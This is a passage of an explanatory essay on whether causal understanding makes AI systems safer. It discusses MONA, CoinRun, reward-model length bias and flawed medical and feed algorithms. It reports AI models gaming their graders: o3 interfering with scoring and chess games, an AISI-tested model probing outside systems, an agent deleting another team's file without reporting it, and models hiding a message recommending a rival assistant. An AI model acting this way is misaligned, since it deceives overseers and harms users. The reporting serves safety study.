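Some tampering takes several steps, and people may not recognise the early ones as part of a harmful plan. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address this by changing how training assigns credit. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose each action for its immediate reward plus the rewards expected later:

reward now + expected sum of later rewards.

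MONA, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, replaces the second term:

reward now + approval now.

The approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be in future, made without seeing what actually follows.

Suppose the software must take two steps to alter the plant's meter. It first loosens a cover, which changes nothing by itself, and then moves a sensor, which raises R by 3. Under ordinary training, loosening the cover earns credit for the later rise, which is more than the repair earns. Under MONA, the only credit it can earn is the manager's approval. A manager who sees no use in a loose cover will not approve, even without recognising it as the start of a trick, so the software repairs the machine first.

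Farquhar, Varma and colleagues used the influence diagrams to prove that a MONA agent, unlike an ordinary agent, has no control incentive over later states and rewards. The MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the current approval, for example by making an action look more useful than it is.

In one of their experiments, a language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. The tests earned reward for being correct, but not for covering the whole task. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. When training used the same rewards but gave the tests no credit for the reward the code later earned, the model had a lower measured reward and wrote better code. The researchers had told the model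 to behave like a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it, which makes the set-up somewhat artificial.

Their Camera Dropbox experiment is closer to the plant. An agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole, which earns 1 point. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both in and score twice. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera, but the MONA agent did not. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents needed a somewhat longer planning horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, agents with some horizons performed well without blocking the camera.

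MONA does not prevent tricks that take a single step. Action T raises R at once, so a MONA agent that received the meter reading as immediate reward would still choose T. In the programming task, the model could have written code that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. The manager could remove R from the reward and use approval alone, but the result would then depend on the manager's own causal model. The table shows how the three actions would score.

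| Action | Meter reading | Reading with calibration held fixed | Approval from a manager who understands the plant | Approval from a manager who trusts the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| T | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last column, the manager knows that T only alters the meter but wrongly believes that C raises output. The software would learn to switch on C, however well it understood the plant. Approval protects against multi-step tampering, but it passes the overseer's causal mistakes on to the software.

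Checking approvals against real results would correct such mistakes, but it would also bring back the original problem. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues showed this with a model that summarised loan applications, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided on each loan from its summary. When approval was based on running a fixed copy of the model to the end and scoring its decision, the trained model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) says that making approval depend entirely on outcomes recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

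Training with MONA also means losing good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give the example of the Go program AlphaGo, which once played a winning move that experts at first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably not have approved it. In early 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because monitoring was likely to catch most harmful behaviour with fewer drawbacks.

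### Is a system without causal understanding harmless?

The trial-and-error learner tampers with the meter, having learned only that T raises R. This is a counterexample to one version of the "too limited" claim, that a system must understand causes to work against the people in charge of it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues leave open whether reward tampering requires advanced causal reasoning, and note that competence often comes before comprehension.

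The claim is more plausible for longer plans. Suppose altering the meter takes ten correct steps in a row, with five options at each, and the reading changes only after the last. Random choices would succeed about once in 9.8 million attempts. A system that only repeats what has worked may therefore never find the sequence, whereas one with a good causal model of the meter could plan all of it before trying any of it.

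Ignorance is weaker protection if intermediate steps are rewarded. If each correct step raised the reading slightly, the trial-and-error learner could find the full sequence in at most fifty tries. Systems trained by reward today also rarely start without prior knowledge. The model in the programming experiment learned its two-step trick from rewards, but it already knew a great deal about code and tests from its earlier training. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how much of the trick came from trial and error and how much from prior understanding.

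Even the record-follower, which is no threat to the manager's control of the plant, could still wear out an expensive machine.

### Does causal understanding make a system safe?

When the objective is right, better causal knowledge moves the software from C to A, which raises true output by 1, or by 3 in the version where C does damage. When the objective is wrong, the same knowledge moves the software from C to T, which replaces a visible failure with a hidden one.

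Closing a loophole also works differently depending on whether the software has a causal model. If the manager seals the meter so that T no longer works, the trial-and-error learner will keep trying T until its stored numbers change, then settle on A. The meter-maximiser will switch to A at once if its model includes the seal. But it can also work out whether some untried action, such as warming the sensor's cable, would raise R by more. The manager would have to anticipate every such action to prevent this. The trial-and-error learner can find such an action only by happening to try it.

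Training a system to cope with change could produce this knowledge. Ceriscioli and Mohan's extension of Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that software that kept R nearly as high as possible through a wide range of changes would need to know how its actions affect the meter. Training that removes the software's causal mistakes about R therefore also pushes it to learn how to tamper with R.

Even with a good objective, gaps in a causal model can be hard to guard against. Manheim gives the example of a regulator who removes birds because they eat crops, without considering that they also eat pests. One proposed safeguard is to make a system prefer actions with little effect on its surroundings. Manheim objects that the system would predict those effects with the same faulty model. In the plant, if the software's model left out the fact that C wears out a machine, it would predict no side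 effects from switching C on.

Garrabrant was more optimistic in the original post, writing that AI systems of the time rarely acted in settings where causal errors mattered, and could easily avoid those errors when they did. Manheim replied, in effect, that people had used their own causal knowledge to choose which actions those systems could take, so the problem would appear only when systems could act more freely. If Manheim is right, passing a test with three well-understood actions gives little assurance about how the same software would behave with access to the whole plant.

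ACED's surrogate trap resembles the meter, but the researchers scored its agents only on the true objective. To test directly how much the objective matters, researchers could run the same system twice with the same available actions and information, rewarding J in one run and R in the other. If the system repaired the machine when rewarded for J but altered the meter when rewarded for R, the objective would be the cause of the tampering, and teaching the system more about causes would not help.

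## Experiments on systems that learned the wrong cause or gamed the score

Trained systems have failed in ways similar to the two failures in the plant. Some, like the record-follower, learned a correlate of success instead of a cause. Others, like the meter-maximiser, learned what actually causes their score to change and exploited it. To tell these failures apart, we need evidence of what a system had learned as well as what it did.

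### A driver that watched the brake light

Imitation learning trains a network to copy an expert from recordings of what the expert saw and did. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings, except that the dashboard is covered in the second network's copy. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so in the recordings it predicts braking very well. The first network learns to brake only when the light is on. This fails on the road because the light stays off until the car has started braking. The second network has less information but drives well, because it learns to brake for pedestrians.

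The imitator in Ortega and colleagues' box experiment failed because the expert knew something that wasn't in the recordings. Here the recordings contain everything the network needs, but the network relies on the wrong part of them.

De Haan and colleagues cite another team's experiments in a realistic driving game as evidence that this happens without a contrived light. The experiments compared a version of the network that received the car's recent path, which reveals what the driver has just been doing, with one that did not.

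| | With the recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the expert's actions in new recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The version with more information predicted the expert's actions better but drove worse. Collisions varied widely between tests, so the collision row is weak evidence by itself.

De Haan and colleagues ran experiments on five control tasks, including the video game Pong and a simulated hopping robot. They added the expert's previous action to the network's input. Networks given this extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as networks without it, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves in new recordings better than the other networks but scored lower when they played. A developer who compared the networks only on recordings would have picked the one that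 played worse.

The proposed remedy finds out by experiment which inputs the network should use:

1. Train one network to work with any subset of its inputs, by hiding a different random subset each time.
2. Let it perform the task with various subsets, and record the total reward for each attempt.
3. Estimate from these results how much each input raises or lowers the reward, and try the promising subsets more often.
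4. Keep the best subset and hide everything else.

Thirty inputs have more than a billion subsets, so the method makes the search manageable by assuming that each input contributes separately. In the two simplest tasks, it found the true causes of the expert's actions after tens of attempts. It also raised scores in all three video games, and in two of them it fully removed the disadvantage of the extra information. A variant that asked the expert what to do in disputed situations worked on the simple tasks but not on the games.

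These were small tests, and in most of them the researchers had planted the misleading input themselves. The method also needs each input to describe one thing, and its results got worse when the researchers scrambled the inputs together in one task. Still, the failure is a clear case of missing causal knowledge, because a network that had learned that braking turns on the light, and that the light doesn't influence the driver, would not have waited for the light before braking.

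### An agent that ran past the coin

An agent that acts for itself during training might avoid the mistakes of an imitator, which only watches. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues tested agents that learned by reward in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earns 10 points and nothing else earns any. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end.

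The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the hazards skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains capable in new conditions but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

*CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained this way collected the coin in 59% of such levels, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.5%. Most of the coins probably lay in the agent's path. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in view behind it.

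The agent could intervene during training, but none of its interventions separated the coin from the end of the level, because reaching one always meant reaching the other. Its experience fitted two explanations of the reward equally well, much as the records of X and Y fitted models A and B. In a second experiment with the same ambiguity, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in training had shown whether colour or shape mattered.

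The agents became much better at pursuing the coin when its position was random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in a level.

Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found that the original agent's internal state did not seem to represent the coin at all, so the agent probably did not recognise the coin and prefer the wall. Letting the agent ask a supervisor for help consistently improved its results. But when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, it asked only after it had made mistakes. This makes sense if the agent's internal state does not change when the coin moves.

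Knowing what causes the reward would have helped the CoinRun agent, while knowing more about enemies and obstacles would only have got it to the wall faster. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous than incompetence because a capable agent can use its abilities to reach much worse outcomes.

In another of their experiments, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key led to a reward. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though the surplus keys were useless. This behaviour is harder to describe as a confusion between cause and correlate, because keys really had caused reward during training.

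### Reward models that favour length

A reward model, the network that imitates people's ratings, usually learns from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. The network gives each answer a score, and training adjusts the scores to fit the choices, typically using

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Suppose raters prefer the longer answer in 700 of 1,000 pairs because informative answers tend to be longer. A reward model that could detect only length would best fit these choices by scoring the longer answer ln(700/300) = 0.85 points higher, so it would also reward padding. Real reward models detect much more than length, but length can still affect their scores because it is easier to measure than the quality of the content.

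More data of the same kind does not always help. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments on three robot tasks in which the system learned its reward function from people's comparisons. The learned functions confused causes with correlates even with many comparisons, regardless of how the researchers collected them.

Early remedies mostly dealt with length directly. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) lists several, including penalties for long answers, data that balances long and short preferred answers, and combining several reward models. Combining models reduced the problem without removing it. A length penalty requires someone to have noticed that length is the problem, and other features can be much harder to foresee. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from an organisation that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, describes how an OpenAI reward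 model came to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Language models trained on it learned to mention creatures, and using their answers to train newer models strengthened the tendency.

The causal methods start by dividing an answer's features into those that should affect its score and those that merely accompany good answers. They then use that division in different ways:

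- **Changing the misleading feature in the data.** A method called RRM adds examples that break the link between a misleading feature and winning. In the invented set above, 400 more pairs in which the shorter answer wins would make the totals equal at 700, and the best-fitting advantage for length would fall from 0.85 to ln(1) = 0.
- **Changing the relevant feature in the data.** CROME, which *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes alongside RRM, creates examples by altering something that ought to matter. For instance, one could insert a factual error into a good answer and mark the original as better.
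- **Changing the training objective.** *Beyond Reward Hacking* builds a causal penalty into the training of the reward model itself, instead of correcting its scores afterwards.
- **Splitting the network's internal description of an answer.** CausalRM, the method in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), separates the causal part of the description from the non-causal part, so that the score can rest on the causal part.
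- **Subtracting what length predicts.** The simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* removes whatever length can predict from both the ratings and the estimate of content, then fits what remains.

CausalRM shows how well this can work for a feature researchers chose in advance. Its average score for mathematical answers barely changed with length, with a standard deviation of 0.03 between length groups. It was also much less sensitive than strong alternatives to whether an answer merely agreed with the user. But a language model trained on these scores won't necessarily write better answers, and we can learn little about goblins from tests on length and agreement.

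Better causal knowledge prevents this failure, but much of it has to come from the developers, who decide which features ought to count. That decision is not always a causal question. If raters like being agreed with, then agreement causes high ratings, and an accurate causal model of the ratings would reward it. Developers who treat agreement as a misleading feature are judging that the raters' preference is a poor guide to what users need. People often draw the same lesson from the ChatGPT update that flattered its users.

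### Whether a model knows that it is cheating

In older cases of reward hacking, the system lacked the knowledge to recognise that it was doing anything wrong. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, gives the example of an agent that gamed its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners without any general knowledge of boats, races or what people expect of a player. METR found that such ignorance no longer explained reward hacking by the leading models of 2025.

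METR's main example was OpenAI's o3, tested on programming and AI research tasks. In some runs, o3 got impossibly high scores by exploiting faults in the scoring or interfering with it, without solving the problem. An early version did this in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that seeing the whole scoring program on RE-Bench made it easier to exploit and may have led the model to consider cheating. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing the program.

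METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans to cheat fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted. A "no" shows that the model could tell the plan was unwanted, but not that it considered this before acting.

Telling o3 to use only methods the designer had probably intended did not appear to reduce cheating. METR ran one task 20 times under each of several instructions. According to MIRI, o3 planned to cheat in 16 of 20 runs with the original instructions and in 19 of 20 when told to use only intended methods, a difference that could easily be chance. When the instructions presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs, though it may have recognised the story as artificial. METR knew of only one comparable case among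 the people who had attempted its tasks, even though they earned more for higher scores.

In these runs, the model's causal knowledge helped it game the score. It had to work out how the scoring worked before it could interfere with it. It also had enough information to recognise that its plan was unwanted. When asked, it could already describe the difference between the score and the task, so teaching it that difference would have been redundant.

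A chess experiment by the research group Palisade leads to a similar conclusion. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that the group told models to win against a chess program they could not beat. o3 never won fairly and interfered with the game in 88% of its runs. The earlier o1-preview tried to interfere in 36% of 123 runs. The test measures what models do when cheating is the only way to reach the stated goal, so its percentages are less informative about ordinary work.

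Later evidence about what models know is more mixed. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that when models were asked about their cheating in AISI's security tests, they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often called it permitted, which AISI thinks may sometimes be an honest misunderstanding. These tasks ask a model to break into a simulated system within set limits, so the boundary is easier to misjudge than in METR's programming tasks. Where a model has misunderstood, a better understanding of the rules might help. But AISI also found cases in which a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took it.

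### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model's answers after the fact are weak evidence of why it acted. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, instead intervened on a suspected cause, which was the model's belief about what its grader rewards. The grader is the automatic process that scores the model's work. They wanted to know whether the model's behaviour depends on that belief.

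Researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while company leaders value honesty. The other set swaps those preferences. Both copies were then given a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. If the model follows its developers, the copy that read that they value honesty should break the promise less often than the other copy. If it follows the grader, that copy should break the promise more often.

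The table shows how often the model broke its promise. The two rows are saved copies from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so neither is the model OpenAI released.

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Højmark and colleagues found a similar though less uniform rise in tests of harmless coding habits, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. They also compared an ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with one trained in reward hacking. Changing the documents moved the ordinary model's behaviour 33 points towards the grader's preference, and the reward-hacking model's 86 points.

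This comes close to running the plant's software twice with the same abilities but different objectives. The late copy had the same skills in both columns, but it behaved very differently depending on what it believed would score well. It broke its promise in only 9% of runs when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, so its knowledge of the grader made its honesty conditional on the expected reward and did not make it dishonest in general.

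The CoinRun remedy would probably not work here. Moving the coin away from the wall in a few levels was enough in CoinRun, because only an agent that pursued the coin still earned the reward. A model that pursues the grader's approval earns full reward however much the situations vary, as long as the grader approves of what the developers want, so training does not penalise it. If the grader makes mistakes, training favours the model that follows them.

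According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Anthropic researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to consider harmful goals and to cooperate with imagined criminals. The experiment suggests that learning to game a score can change a model's behaviour well beyond the task, but it is weak evidence of how often a model would find such tricks unaided, because the researchers supplied hints.

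### Whether cheating rises with capability

Højmark and colleagues' late copy was more capable than the early one and more likely to follow the grader. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) made a broader comparison, using eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something unwanted. In one, the model sorts a user's email and finds a message recommending a better email assistant. The researchers measure how much more often it hides this message than a similar one recommending a replacement for a different assistant. This separates self-serving behaviour from a general tendency to hide advertisements.

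The experiments compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model from the first by adding reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The second model gamed the setting more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in programming settings and 43% in the others. Part of the increase reflects ability, because some of the first models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. Letting a model reason for longer also raised the rate slightly, with exceptions in some settings. For two Claude models, turning reasoning off produced the highest rates or tied for the highest.

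AISI found no clear trend in how often five newer models tried to cheat. *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news article by 茄子 (2026), reports the figures from AISI's chart. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. GPT-5.4 had 475 runs, and the others presumably had about as many, so the differences between the three OpenAI models could be due to chance.

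The widest comparison, from December 2026, is in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan. It reports how often agents built on 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks. Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the scenarios cover 11 simulated environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

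| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. The rates have large margins of error. Claude Opus 5.5's rate could plausibly be as low as 1.2% or as high as 7.8%, so its exact rank among the leaders is uncertain, but margins of this size could not explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

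Gray Swan's definition covers both fooling a scorer and achieving a goal in a harmful way. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. Some failures like this could happen because the agent didn't foresee the consequences, and better causal knowledge would prevent those. A single cheating rate can't show how many failures had this cause.

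In this table, the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat least. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier relative of the model in the top row, was also the best at finding and repairing hidden causes in ACED. Being good at causal reasoning evidently doesn't force a model to game its score. But we can't conclude that capability reduces cheating, because the companies also train their models differently, and training affects both capability and cheating. The paired comparisons control better for differences in training, and in those, cheating rose with reinforcement learning. Most plausibly, reinforcement learning teaches models to exploit scores, and other training can largely undo this. AISI also attributes the differences between models more to training methods, including alignment training, than to raw ability. Anthropic reports that a related problem, which it calls biased reasoning, has decreased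 across its released models, and suspects that improved training environments are responsible.

Instructions not to cheat have also become more effective since METR's tests of o3, though not reliably so. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Cheating fell from 33.0% of runs with ordinary instructions to 8.5% when the prompt listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure. However, four models cheated more under anti-cheating instructions. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching for published answers towards probing the test system. Models that understood the tests well enough could cheat in other ways when one was forbidden.

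Harm can increase even when the rate stays flat or falls. A configuration mistake made one of AISI's tasks impossible to solve. A less capable model would probably have given up, but this one kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against weaker defences.

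Low rates may also make the models look better behaved than they are. Højmark and colleagues put false beliefs into training documents because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 recognised such a test and submitted the code that users were said to want. METR warned in 2025 that punishing models for cheating that a monitor detects could teach them to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Anthropic later wrote in its review of cybersecurity incidents that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

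## Evidence from systems in use

Hospitals and companies already base decisions on predictions and scores from software. Most of what we know about how these systems fail comes from case reports. A case report can establish that a failure happened, and often how, but not how common such failures are, because failures usually come to light only when somebody has unusual access to a system. Case reports also rarely show what the system represented internally. Most of the well-documented cases involve programs that predict or rank, so we can learn little from them about current language models. The main exception is a 2025 update to ChatGPT.

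### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, according to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). On one dataset the networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an older statistical method. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

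The project also tried a less accurate system that produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked very well. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. Without hospital treatment, pneumonia patients with asthma would have had a much higher risk of dying than average.

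The records showed how often patients with asthma die when they receive the usual treatment. To decide whom to send home, a hospital needs to know how often these patients would die at home. The causal mistake was to use the first figure in place of the second. The plan for using the predictions was as much to blame as the software, which had correctly predicted what it was trained to predict. The dataset that Caruana and colleagues later reanalysed contained 46 facts about each patient, but not the treatment that followed.

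The researchers noticed the problem before any patient was harmed. They had been considering the neural networks for a clinical trial, but reasoned that the networks must also have learned that asthma lowers risk, and used logistic regression instead. Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but they could correct it by changing a single number. They could have corrected the networks' treatment of asthma too, for example by retraining them without asthma patients. They held the networks back because they could not see which other patterns needed fixing. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have looked low-risk because doctors treated them aggressively.

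This caution seems justified. Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on records of 14,199 patients, and the asthma pattern appeared again. The model also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower risk, and the researchers suspected the same cause. The abstract of a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that the 1990s network had probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease, which nobody had noticed because the rule-based system had no rules about them. This is an inference, since the researchers examined readable models trained on the same kind of data, not the network itself.

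### The health-cost algorithm

Better causal knowledge would have corrected the pneumonia model, but not the software that Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. US health systems use this commercial product to choose patients for programmes that give extra help with complex health needs. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, a score in the top 3% automatically identified a patient for the programme, and a score in the top 45% prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

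The software's objective was to predict each patient's medical costs in the coming year. Cost is a convenient proxy for need because sicker people generally receive more care and insurers record the spending. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because of barriers to getting care and differences in how the health system treats them. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score. At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

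A developer who checked the software's predictions against actual costs would have found little wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to incur costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The software did not use race as an input. A perfect causal model of costs would have ranked patients in much the same way, because access to care affects costs. The people who chose cost as the objective made the mistake, although that choice was common in the industry and one aim of the programme was to save money.

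To estimate the harm, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated swapping healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second figure is a target that no predictor is likely to reach, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses. The researchers also trained new models that differed only in what they predicted:

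| What the model predicts | Black patients among the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the objective, while keeping the inputs and training method the same, nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Human review corrected much less. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores.

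The researchers could trace the cause because they had the software's inputs, predictions and objective as well as the patients' medical records, which outsiders rarely get. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried an objective that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84% to 7,758.

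The new objective still relies on the causal assumption that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the programme. A very ill patient might gain little from extra appointments, while the same appointments might prevent a crisis for a healthier one. A hospital that predicts need accurately therefore still does not know which patients the programme will help.

### Predictions that make themselves come true

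van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical hospital that confuses a patient's prospects with the benefit of treatment. The hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer end-stage cancer patients because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and then treats only the patients with the best prospects. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the people it would help.

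To illustrate the effect on the model's accuracy with invented numbers, suppose the hospital has 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones, and used to give them all radiotherapy. The treatment raises survival from 20% to 40% for fast-growing tumours and leaves it at 80% for slow-growing ones. From the old records, the model learns to predict death for patients with fast-growing tumours and survival for those with slow-growing ones.

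| | Treat everyone (old rule) | Treat only slow-growing tumours (model's rule) | Treat only fast-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Total survivors out of 200 | 120 | 100 | 120 |
| Correct predictions | 70% | 80% | 70% |

Under the model's rule, 20 more patients die, yet the model becomes more accurate because more of the patients it predicted would die now do. Its AUC also rises, from 0.71 to 0.80. The rule in the last column spares half the patients the side effects without causing any extra deaths, but under that rule the model is no more accurate than before. A hospital that chose between the two new rules by the model's accuracy would pick the harmful one.

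No test on the old records could have shown that withholding treatment would do harm, because everyone in them received treatment. The records would look the same if radiotherapy did nothing for fast-growing tumours and 40 of those 100 patients survived anyway, but withholding treatment would then be harmless. Data from a second hospital that treats everyone would have the same gap.

Another common check is calibration: of the patients given a 40% chance of survival, about 40% should survive. In the example, only 20% survive under the new rule, so this check would at least show that something had changed. But a helpful model can fail it too. If doctors give an effective drug to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of them will have one than the model predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after its introduction has either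 left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment has no effect. A common response to poor calibration is to update the model with new data. In the example, the updated model would correctly give patients with fast-growing tumours a 20% chance of survival, and the hospital would go on withholding the treatment that could double it.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the best check is a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen doctors or other caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose caregivers don't have it. In the example, survival would be about 50% with the model and 60% without it. Comparing outcomes before and after the model's introduction is easier but less reliable, because other things may have changed too. Developers can also build models that predict the outcome under each treatment, but they need data or assumptions about what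 happens to untreated patients.

The proofs cover a simplified setting in which the model adds one two-valued characteristic and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. They show that a model can be accurate while its use harms patients, but not how often this happens. Doctors do use predictions to guide treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score, which is intended to help avoid over-treating lung cancer patients with poor prospects, though they do not show that it has harmed anyone. They also found that US and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focused mainly on predictive performance, and monitoring that would not reveal this kind of harm.

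### Feeds that maximise engagement

A social media feed acts directly on the people whose behaviour it predicts. The software typically ranks posts by how likely a user is to click, reply or keep watching. The platform optimises for this engagement as a proxy for what the user wants, but people can also engage with a post because it makes them angry.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested how well engagement on Twitter works as a proxy for what users want. The researchers asked 806 users to rate the first ten posts the ranking software would have shown them and the ten latest posts from accounts they followed. The political posts the software chose expressed much more anger than those among the latest posts, by 0.75 standard deviations. Users rated the software's choices slightly higher overall,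 by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political choices lower, by 0.18. Engagement was therefore a passable guide to what users wanted in general, but a poor one for political posts. Ranking the same posts by users' own ratings reduced the anger but also removed many posts from the other political side.

These ratings describe reactions to individual posts. Field experiments, which change people's feeds and measure their attitudes later, are better evidence of lasting effects. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 users of X (formerly Twitter) to the ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and shifted users' views on policy and current events in a conservative direction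 by 0.12. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed party loyalty or hostility between supporters of the two parties.

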